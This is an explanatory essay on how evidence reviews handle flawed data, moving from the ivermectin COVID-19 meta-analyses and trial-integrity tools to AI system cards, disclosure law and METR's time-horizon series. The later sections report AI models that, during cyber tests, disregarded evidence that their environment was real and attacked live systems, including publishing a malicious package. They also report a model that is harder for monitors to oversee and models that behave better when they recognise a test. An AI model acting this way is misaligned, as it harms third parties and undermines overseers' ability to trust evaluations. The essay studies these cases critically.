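|---|---|
| First presentation, around January 2021 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35) |
| Preprint, January 2021 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.52) |
| Journal article, July 2021 | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Reanalysis without the suspect trial | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
| Reanalysis without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |
| Reanalysis with low-risk trials only | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

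The estimated reduction in deaths with ivermectin had already fallen from 83% to 75% and then 56% as more trials came in, before anyone questioned the data. That should have worried readers, because new evidence on a real effect ought to raise the estimate about as often as it lowers it.

Without the Elgazzar trial, the analysis still showed 38% fewer deaths with ivermectin, and the result remained statistically significant, though barely. A review team that only removed the withdrawn trial and reran the analysis would still have reported that ivermectin reduces deaths.

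The suspect trial had an outsized effect because its result was so extreme, with a risk ratio of 0.08 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.35. Because that interval is so wide, the trial would carry only about a tenth of the weight in an inverse-variance pool with all the others, but adding it would still move the estimate from 0.62 to about 0.51.

The larger change came from dropping trials with weak methods. In one of these, patients in the two groups differed noticeably at the start, which suggests that the randomisation had failed. Hill's team already knew about such problems, because it had rated every trial's risk of bias in the January preprint. But it pooled the trials regardless of their ratings, and acted on the ratings only when the withdrawal prompted it to.

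The interval in the last row runs from 44% fewer deaths to 66% more, so the low-risk trials were too small to show whether ivermectin reduces or increases deaths. Larger trials later provided better evidence for outpatients. Cochrane's second version included six trials with 2,860 outpatients and concluded, with moderate certainty, that the drug probably has little or no effect on deaths among them. For hospital patients, it had only three trials with 230 people and remained uncertain.

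Hill's team chose its exclusions after it knew the results, which would normally invite suspicion. The team handled this well by showing the estimate at each stage of exclusion, so readers could use the estimate they found convincing.

### Reviews that missed the withdrawal

For the Italian review, *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19*, Cruciani, Pati and colleagues (2021) searched for trials up to June 2021 and found 11, including Elgazzar's. They submitted the review in August, at least two weeks after Research Square had withdrawn Elgazzar's preprint. In their *Correction* (2021), they say they did not know about the withdrawal, even though *The Guardian* had reported it in July. The correction was published 97 days after the review.

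They argue that their conclusions hardly changed, and this is mostly fair. They had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and called the support for ivermectin limited. But they had also found fewer deaths on ivermectin among patients who were severely ill at the outset. Without the withdrawn trial, the difference in that group was 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, with an interval from 30 fewer to 2 more, so the evidence no longer clearly showed a reduction.

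A low GRADE rating therefore protected the main conclusion, but a false result remained in a subgroup, where few people would look for it. Rerunning the search just before submission might not have helped, because a search for new trials can easily miss a notice about an old one. The team needed a separate check of the trials it had already included, as COVID-NMA did by comparing its trials with the Retraction Watch database.

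Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) reports that another journal acted later still, attaching expressions of concern to two more reviews favourable to ivermectin about seven months after the withdrawal. One was by a group led by Pierre Kory, an American doctor who campaigned for the drug. The other review had 37 citations by then.

### A meta-analysis in real time

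Slow updating was not the main problem with reviews of ivermectin. The anonymous website ivmmeta.com, which described itself as a "real-time meta-analysis of 67 studies", added studies far faster than Cochrane did, but it was not the best source on the drug. It consistently showed large benefits, and advocates of ivermectin cited it often.

The site lacked nearly all the other features of a systematic review. Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical evidence, quotes a published criticism that websites of this kind had no registered protocol, search strategy or criteria for including studies, and did not assess the quality of the studies or the certainty of the pooled results.

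The site's arithmetic also exaggerated ivermectin's apparent benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, a blog post on the studies the site listed, explains that many of the site's results rested on one death in the placebo group and none in the ivermectin group. Dividing by zero makes the apparent benefit infinite, so the site replaced it with a very large finite number. The site exaggerated harm in the same way when ivermectin patients did worse, but few studies had that result.

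Statisticians usually handle a group with no deaths by adding half an event to each group. With 50 patients in each group and a single death on placebo, the risk ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, which looks like two thirds fewer deaths. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 8, so one death provides almost no information about the drug's effect. A site that displays the risk ratio prominently and the interval much less so can mislead readers even when it is completely up to date.

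### Whether reviewers should demand each patient's record

In a 2021 letter to *Nature Medicine* responding to the affair, Lawrence and several colleagues, including the Australian epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, called on reviewers to obtain individual participant data for every trial. ScienceAlert reports that they wanted reviewers to exclude any trial whose investigators would not or could not provide the data, while Gizmodo reports that reviewers could instead rate such a trial as being at high risk of bias.

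Their case rests on how the Egyptian trial's problems were discovered. Copied patients are fairly easy to see in a spreadsheet with a row for each person, but impossible to find in a table of averages. Checking individual records also exposed problems in a Lebanese trial of ivermectin, which Hill's team also removed because several patients appeared to be duplicates. The letter acknowledged that the proposal would change "nearly universally accepted practice over many decades". Meyerowitz-Katz told ScienceAlert that he did not expect many people to adopt it.

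*Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), a reply in the same journal, argued against dismissing the usual method yet. The ivermectin reviews partly support this view. Without patient records, the first version of Cochrane's review found no good evidence of benefit. Collins also summarises a review of ten trials by Roman and colleagues, published two weeks before the withdrawal, which advised against using the drug. Their risk ratio for death was 0.37, lower than Hill's, but its interval ran from 0.12 to 1.13 and they rated the certainty as very low. They did not treat a handful of weak trials as proof that ivermectin worked, though they may have gone too far in the other direction by calling it "not a viable option".

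A strict rule requiring patient records would also exclude many honest trials, because investigators have to anonymise the records before sharing them and many don't answer emails. In a pandemic, reviewers would be waiting for files while doctors were choosing treatments. A careful forger could still pass the check by inventing a spreadsheet with no repeated rows.

A narrower rule would be easier to follow. Reviewers could ask for patient records only when a single trial noticeably changes the pooled result, and leave that trial out of the main analysis until the records arrive. The rule would probably have applied to Elgazzar's trial, although leaving out that trial alone would not have overturned Hill's conclusion. AI evaluators could apply a similar rule to transcripts of a model's attempts at each task, the nearest equivalent to patient records.

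### Cochrane's integrity check

Cochrane's ivermectin team took another approach, and looked for warning signs that reviewers could check without the patient data. In its second version, Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, it applied a new tool called the Research Integrity Assessment to old and new trials alike. The reviewers go through six questions in order:

1. Has anyone retracted the trial or raised a formal concern about it?
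2. Did the investigators register it before recruiting patients?
3. Did an ethics committee approve it, and did patients give written consent?
4. Is the list of authors plausible for a trial of this kind?
5. Are the methods plausible?
6. Are the results plausible?

A trial that passes all six questions goes into the review. A clear failure, such as a retraction or late registration, rules it out. If any answer is unclear, the reviewers write to the investigators and list the trial publicly as "awaiting classification". It stays out of the analysis until the reviewers learn enough to include or exclude it. The Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine (LSTM) hosts the Cochrane group responsible for the review. Its statement, *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* (2022), says that doubtful studies stayed on hold until their authors could vouch for them.

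The category is useful for a living review because people usually suspect a problem with a trial well before they can prove it. Without it, reviewers who doubt a trial must either pool it as if nothing were wrong or exclude it, which looks like an accusation of fraud.

The check removed seven of the 14 trials in the first version. Six had not been registered in advance, and the seventh turned out not to be randomised. The team added four new trials, for a total of 11, and listed 28 more as awaiting classification, some because their results were unpublished.

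However, Cochrane's living review took longer to update than Hill's ordinary one. Cochrane searched every week until 16 December 2021 but published its second version 11 months after the first. Hill's team replaced its article in about six months. Cochrane had less to correct because it had not claimed any benefit from ivermectin in its first version.

### What the check did to 206 trials

The tool's developers later tried it on a much larger set of 206 trials from 23 reviews of COVID-19 drugs, 13 of them Cochrane reviews (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*). Just over a quarter of the trials passed.

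| Result | Trials | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | 57 (28%) | |
| Awaiting classification | 79 (38%) | Unclear ethics approval |
| Excluded | 59 (29%) | No registration before recruitment (51); retraction (8) |
| Not a randomised trial | 11 (5%) | Misclassified by the original reviewers |

A beginner and a more experienced reviewer assessed each trial independently, and they often disagreed. Their overall kappa was 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed well on retractions (0.75) but little better than chance on whether results were plausible (0.12), the question most relevant to fabricated data. In the first round, the beginners passed eight trials and the experienced reviewers passed 39. The team then decided to have a senior reviewer recheck most of the assessments, which it had not planned.

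The team sent 165 queries to trial investigators, allowed two weeks for an answer and another week after a reminder, and received 35 replies. Those replies led the team to clear 28 trials, so many of the 79 still unresolved may be sound trials whose investigators never answered.

Late registration makes a trial's results harder to check but, as Weibel and colleagues acknowledge, is not evidence that they are false. The team compared its ratings with the original reviewers' judgements of bias and found no relationship. Among trials that passed the check, 38% had a low risk of bias, against 30% of those that did not. Reviewers need both assessments because a fabricated trial can appear to have excellent methods, but this result also means that the check may discard many well-run trials.

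The team then reran the main analysis of 20 reviews using only trials that had passed. The median analysis lost 60% of its trials. The direction of the effect rarely changed, though the interval often became wider, and the interpretation changed in nine of the 20. These five reviews show the range (the figures for anticoagulants are odds ratios and the rest are risk ratios):

| Drug and review | Original result for deaths | Trials that passed |
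|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids, Cochrane | 0.89 (0.80 to 1.00), 9 trials | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97), 4 trials |
| Remdesivir, Cochrane | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.06), 4 trials | 0.90 (0.75 to 1.08), 3 trials |
| Ivermectin, another publisher | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.88), 12 trials | 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05), 1 trial |
| Anticoagulants, another publisher | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.72), 9 studies | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.38), 1 trial |
| Vitamin D, Cochrane | 0.58 (0.05 to 7.20), 2 trials | No trials left |

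For corticosteroids, the check removed five of the nine trials and the interval narrowed, probably because the remaining trials had similar results. For ivermectin, it removed 11 of 12 trials, and the drug's effect on deaths, which it had appeared to halve, became completely uncertain. In the anticoagulant review, six of the nine studies were not randomised, which should have been clear from an ordinary reading of the papers.

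The fact that the direction of effect rarely changed is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Integrity checks make little difference where large, well-documented trials dominate, and reviewers could probably skip most of them in those cases. The checks matter most for drugs with many small trials, where a confident conclusion usually becomes inconclusive. A guideline panel would want to know that even if the point estimate stayed on the same side of 1.

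The first assessment took 21 to 27 minutes per trial. Weibel and colleagues did not record the time spent on correspondence and settling disagreements, but say it was much longer.

### INSPECT-SR and the spread of retracted trials

A larger group has since produced a more flexible tool. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, used ivermectin as their leading example of why reviewers need such a tool. They adopted Cochrane's definition of a problematic study as one that raises serious questions about whether its data or findings can be trusted, whether or not it has been retracted.

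*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking trials. Its developers began with a long list of possible checks and tried them on trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. They then surveyed experts in two rounds, showing them everyone's scores after the first, and kept a check for discussion only if at least 80% rated it as clearly useful. The finished tool has 21 checks: three on retractions and similar notices, five on the trial's conduct and openness, two on its text and figures, and 11 on its results. Testers took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

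The Research Integrity Assessment excludes trials that were registered late, whereas INSPECT-SR has reviewers weigh the answers to all its questions and rate each trial as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Reviewers leave out trials with serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without those that have some. This keeps more of the evidence than a long "awaiting classification" list does, and lets readers see whether the doubtful trials change the result. However, two teams may rate the same trial differently, and the poor agreement on plausibility in Weibel's study suggests that this will happen often. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that the tool can't distinguish fraud from a serious honest mistake, and that a bad rating is not an accusation of misconduct.

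The VITALITY study, which Xu and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2025, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed its direction in just over 8%. Guideline panels rely on such reviews, so an error can reach doctors through a guideline that never cites the retracted trial, and the panel may have no reason to check on that trial.

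These figures probably understate the damage, because a retraction can take years and many bad trials never receive one.

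## Developers' system cards as evidence: what they report and what they leave out

Reviewers who doubted the ivermectin trials could consult trial registers, ask about ethics approval and, in the Egyptian case, examine the patients' records. Reviewers of AI safety evaluations usually have to start from a system card, which the developer writes about its own product, publishes on its own website and can change at any time. No referee has to approve the card, and no register shows what the developer planned to test.

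### Extracting one result

A review team could use a standard form to extract data from AI evaluations, as it does for trial reports. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, for more serious misaligned behaviour (acting against its users' or developers' intentions). The table shows how much of the form that statement would fill.

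| Item | What the statement gives |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol; no dated version of either |
| Scaffold | Tasks from Codex; no settings or tools |
| Number of tasks | More than 54,000 |
| Attempts at each task | Blank |
| Scoring rule | Flags for "higher-severity" misbehaviour; who or what raised them is blank |
| Human baseline | Blank; the earlier model is the only comparison |
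| Result | Roughly half as many flags |
| Uncertainty | Blank |
| Date of the protocol | Blank |
| Changes since publication | Blank |

This overview is more like a trial's abstract than its full report, and it links to further detail. A reviewer would next have to look for the missing information, since its absence here doesn't prove that OpenAI kept no record.

These omissions matter to anyone who reads only the summary. Suppose Sol and Astra attempted the same 54,000 tasks. If Sol received 540 flags and Astra 270, the ratio of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.58. If Sol received 12 and Astra six, the interval would run from 0.19 to 1.33, and Astra might be no better than Sol. The precision depends much more on the number of flags, which the summary omits, than on the number of tasks.

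The scoring rule also matters because OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that overseers can detect its misbehaviour less easily. If a monitoring program raised the flags, some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that the program missed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both findings, but a reviewer can't connect them without knowing how the flags arose.

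The card also discusses evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as patients may behave differently when they know doctors are watching. Under GRADE, reviewers would mark the evidence down because test conditions differ from ordinary use.

### Which model, and which version of the card

Even the model's name can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A hacking test could give very different scores under the two names, so a reviewer needs to know which safeguards were on.

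Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and opens with a list of corrections made two days later. In three sections, Anthropic had labelled figures "Mythos" when they showed Fable. It had also reported that Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, came at "max" effort, when it came at "high". The effort level controls how much computing the model uses on a problem.

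These are small errors, and a dated list of corrections at the front of the document is good practice. *The BMJ*'s reviewers, by contrast, changed their statistical model without mentioning it in the box of changes. But each list covers only one card, and cards often rely on each other.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic relied on its earlier rating of Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new alignment properties of concern. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general risk rating for misaligned models to "low". Anyone using the Opus 5 card after that needed to know about this change, which Anthropic announced in a different document. Medicine has the same problem when a guideline relies on a review that included a retracted trial.

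Anthropic has also corrected an old conclusion. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how the company revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The old rating was wrong because Anthropic had been mistaken about its safeguards; the model had not changed, and nobody had retested its abilities.

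### Four proposed reporting standards

Researchers have proposed several standards for what developers should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and was written after consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes describing the circumstances of an evaluation. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents a public database that assembles much of the information automatically.

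| Standard | What developers or evaluators should report | Main gap for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Relevance to a real threat; construction and scoring of the test; efforts to draw out the model's best performance; model and human results; what results would have overturned the conclusion | Covers chemical and biological tests only |
| Audit Cards | Who ran the evaluation; its scope and methods; access to the model; safeguards on the process; arrangements for review | Concentrates on circumstances more than on results |
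| EvalCards | Benchmark (a standard test), metric and prompting method for each score; safety results; outside risk assessments; a procedure for challenging claims | The sample card has no columns for attempts, uncertainty or a human baseline |
| Evaluation Cards | Design of the test; settings for each run; source of each score; whether scores are comparable | Leaves plans made before the test to separate registers |

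All four are voluntary. STREAM comes closest to the form a review team would use, and it includes a three-page template to reduce the work for developers. Developers who follow it state which results would have overturned their conclusion, which is especially useful because it makes a worrying score harder to explain away afterwards.

The evidence on reporting is discouraging, though much of it concerns ordinary benchmarks. Staufer and colleagues found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their card for three models using published material. For OLMo 2, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, they found one safety score, 80.6, with no metric given, and no outside risk assessment. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they found no safety results and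 could not identify the metric for six of its 11 ability scores. This is a raw model for others to build on, so missing safety tests are less surprising than for a finished product.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These settings include the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

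The comparison may be a little unfair to developers. The database draws on structured records, so a setting mentioned on page 140 of a system card could count as missing. A reviewer who read through the card would eventually find it.

A more serious problem is that, for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings probably explain many of these differences, but they still suggest that a score nobody else has checked could easily have come out several points higher or lower.

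Part of the confusion comes from imprecise test names, since two scores "on MATH" may come from different sets of questions. Reuel and colleagues, for example, trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" to MATH-500, a version of that test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

Developers can also use the database to state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, out of use or superseded. If they leave this field empty, the site doesn't display it, so readers can't tell a current benchmark from an abandoned one. Cochrane's unused "What's New" tables create the same problem.

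### Evaluations that nobody can count

Reuel and colleagues registered the plan for their literature review in advance, and in their framework they recommend that evaluators register their plans too. But AI safety has no public register where developers list the evaluations they intend to run.

Without a register, nobody can measure how common selective reporting is in system cards. Kapp and colleagues could detect switched outcomes in COVID-19 trials only because investigators had filed their original outcomes in a public register. A reader of a system card sees only the results the developer chose to publish. The card would look the same whether the developer ran no other tests or dozens, and whether it chose the scoring rule before or after seeing the answers.

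A system card can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a hacking test, each with 150 different tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/150), or about 4 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, at around 44%. A card that reported only this version would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

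Reviewers can compare successive system cards and ask why a developer dropped a test, but this is a weak check because developers often have a good reason to do so. For example, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is.

Models that developers never release are even harder to count. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model appeared more powerful than the company's best Mythos model. The public learned about it from a risk report, a separate document on the dangers of the company's models as a group. Such models are like completed trials without a journal article, except that the company may already be using them in its daily work.

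### What the EU and California require

EU law now governs some disclosure. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate and adversarially test them. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before release.

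The Code requires a company to revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. The Code therefore combines the two update triggers that Cochrane let its teams choose between.

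However, these reports go to a regulator. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The AI Office may therefore have something close to a living review of each model that the public cannot read.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, does more for the public. Its strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

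The company must also publish its general safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. If it removes sensitive details from a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires companies to publish a new transparency report when they release a model. It sets no schedule for revising a report that later evidence contradicts, though it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, but they need not publish these summaries. Under either regime, a company can meet its public reporting duties without giving the number of attempts, a confidence interval or the date of a protocol.

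### Simulations that were connected to the internet

Two episodes in 2026 show how later information can change what a published evaluation means. In the first, the developer had been wrong about its test conditions.

When developers test a model's hacking ability, they usually tell it that everything it can reach is simulated. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

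In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in four cases to be misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Unintended internet access during a cyber evaluation is like some patients in a placebo group taking the drug. The model might look up a solution and score too high, or waste its attempts on the wrong target and score too low. Reviewers need to check each affected result, which they can do only if the developer identifies the runs. A form for extracting data from cyber evaluations should therefore record the model's network access and how the evaluators confirmed it.

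Anthropic designed the same runs to measure what the models could do, but they also showed what the models tended to do when the instructions conflicted with the evidence. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August. A review team that extracted only the success rates would have missed how the models tended to behave, which was the more important finding. This is a good reason to ask developers for transcripts.

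In the next card, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also rated alignment risk as low instead of very low. The card was published on 1 September, 33 days after the first disclosure, which was much faster than Cochrane usually updated its living reviews. But the update came partly because Anthropic had a new model to release.

### How the August risk report described faster research

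In the second episode, a number was almost exactly on a threshold. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

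The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

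In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

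METR's own estimate was too uncertain to show that the public wording was false. Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic erred by turning an estimate with a wide margin on both sides into a firm statement about one side. Cochrane's rules on when to write "probably" or "may" are meant to prevent this.

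News coverage simplified the finding again. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that the company is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, the February edition, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the conclusion relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and on evidence the public could not see. METR's later work shows why a survey is weak evidence here. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models' progress had sped up by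 a factor of about two.

These reviews also have versions, which don't always match the documents that readers can see. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The public could read the version dated 11 February. METR had received the other on 3 March and was still expecting Anthropic to update the public version to resemble it. METR handled this as well as it could by dating both versions and adding an appendix on the differences between its two reviews.

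### Reasons for withholding detail

For its November assessment, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with Anthropic staff. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

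Developers give two main reasons for withholding information. In its February report on sabotage, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. In its general risk report that month, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the appendix's title in the table of contents.

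The misuse argument is strong for some tests. A detailed question about growing a dangerous virus, with the correct answer, could help someone do it. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have memorized the answers.

Omissions made for competitive reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument suits the company, but it also has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary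 on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them.

Neither reason applies to most of the blanks in the form at the start of this section. A developer would give very little help to a terrorist or a competitor by stating that it had attempted each task five times, under a plan dated 3 May, with a 95% interval of 40% to 56%. The same is true of a list of every evaluation it had run, with sensitive names replaced by numbers. For evidence that must stay secret, METR's approach is a reasonable model. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which of its conclusions they have to take on trust.

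## METR's time-horizon estimates: new versions, a correction and disputed scoring

METR could publish only part of what it learned inside Anthropic, but it also controls its own series of measurements. Since March 2025 it has published estimates of how long a software task AI models can complete on their own, adding new models as companies release them. The series is probably the closest thing in AI evaluation to a living dataset. In the first 15 months of the series, METR changed the tasks, corrected a statistical mistake and ran short of tasks hard enough for the best models.

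### How a time horizon works

METR's time-horizon estimates began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

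The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to try the same tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had to use an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks where this didn't produce a usable time.

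METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR calculated an h of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR's results imply a β of about 0.6. At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 0.25, so the horizon is 719 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. Opus 4.6 therefore had a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of little more than an hour. The 50% figure gets most of the attention, but the 80% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether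 to leave a model to work unsupervised.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Version 1.1 and the scores it changed

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates on 29 January 2026. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, a free package from the UK's AI Security Institute.

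METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available or would not work with the new software without major changes, and some had been too weak to affect the trend. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
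| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Both versions of METR's time-horizon estimates covered the same models, but the new version lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied yearly growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

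METR checked how much of the change came from the new software by running several models on both packages. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect on the old tasks, and 116 in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect on the new ones. The tasks therefore mattered more than the software, at least for the final scores.

METR concedes that it had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, and that they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The lack of criteria is the main weakness of version 1.1 as an update. METR chose the tasks when it already knew a good deal about which kinds of work models did well, and a Cochrane protocol is meant to prevent choices made with that kind of knowledge.

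METR's estimates of progress for models since 2023 sped up largely because METR had changed the test, but readers could easily mistake the revision for news about AI. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, correctly said that METR's "estimates of AI progress have gotten a lot faster" and called this the most relevant news for AI-watchers.

The old values remained available. METR published both sets side by side in its announcement and put the data for both in a public archive. Its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers both versions and a dated log of updates. The log records each new model but not the switch to version 1.1, which readers learn about from a label and a link higher up the page.

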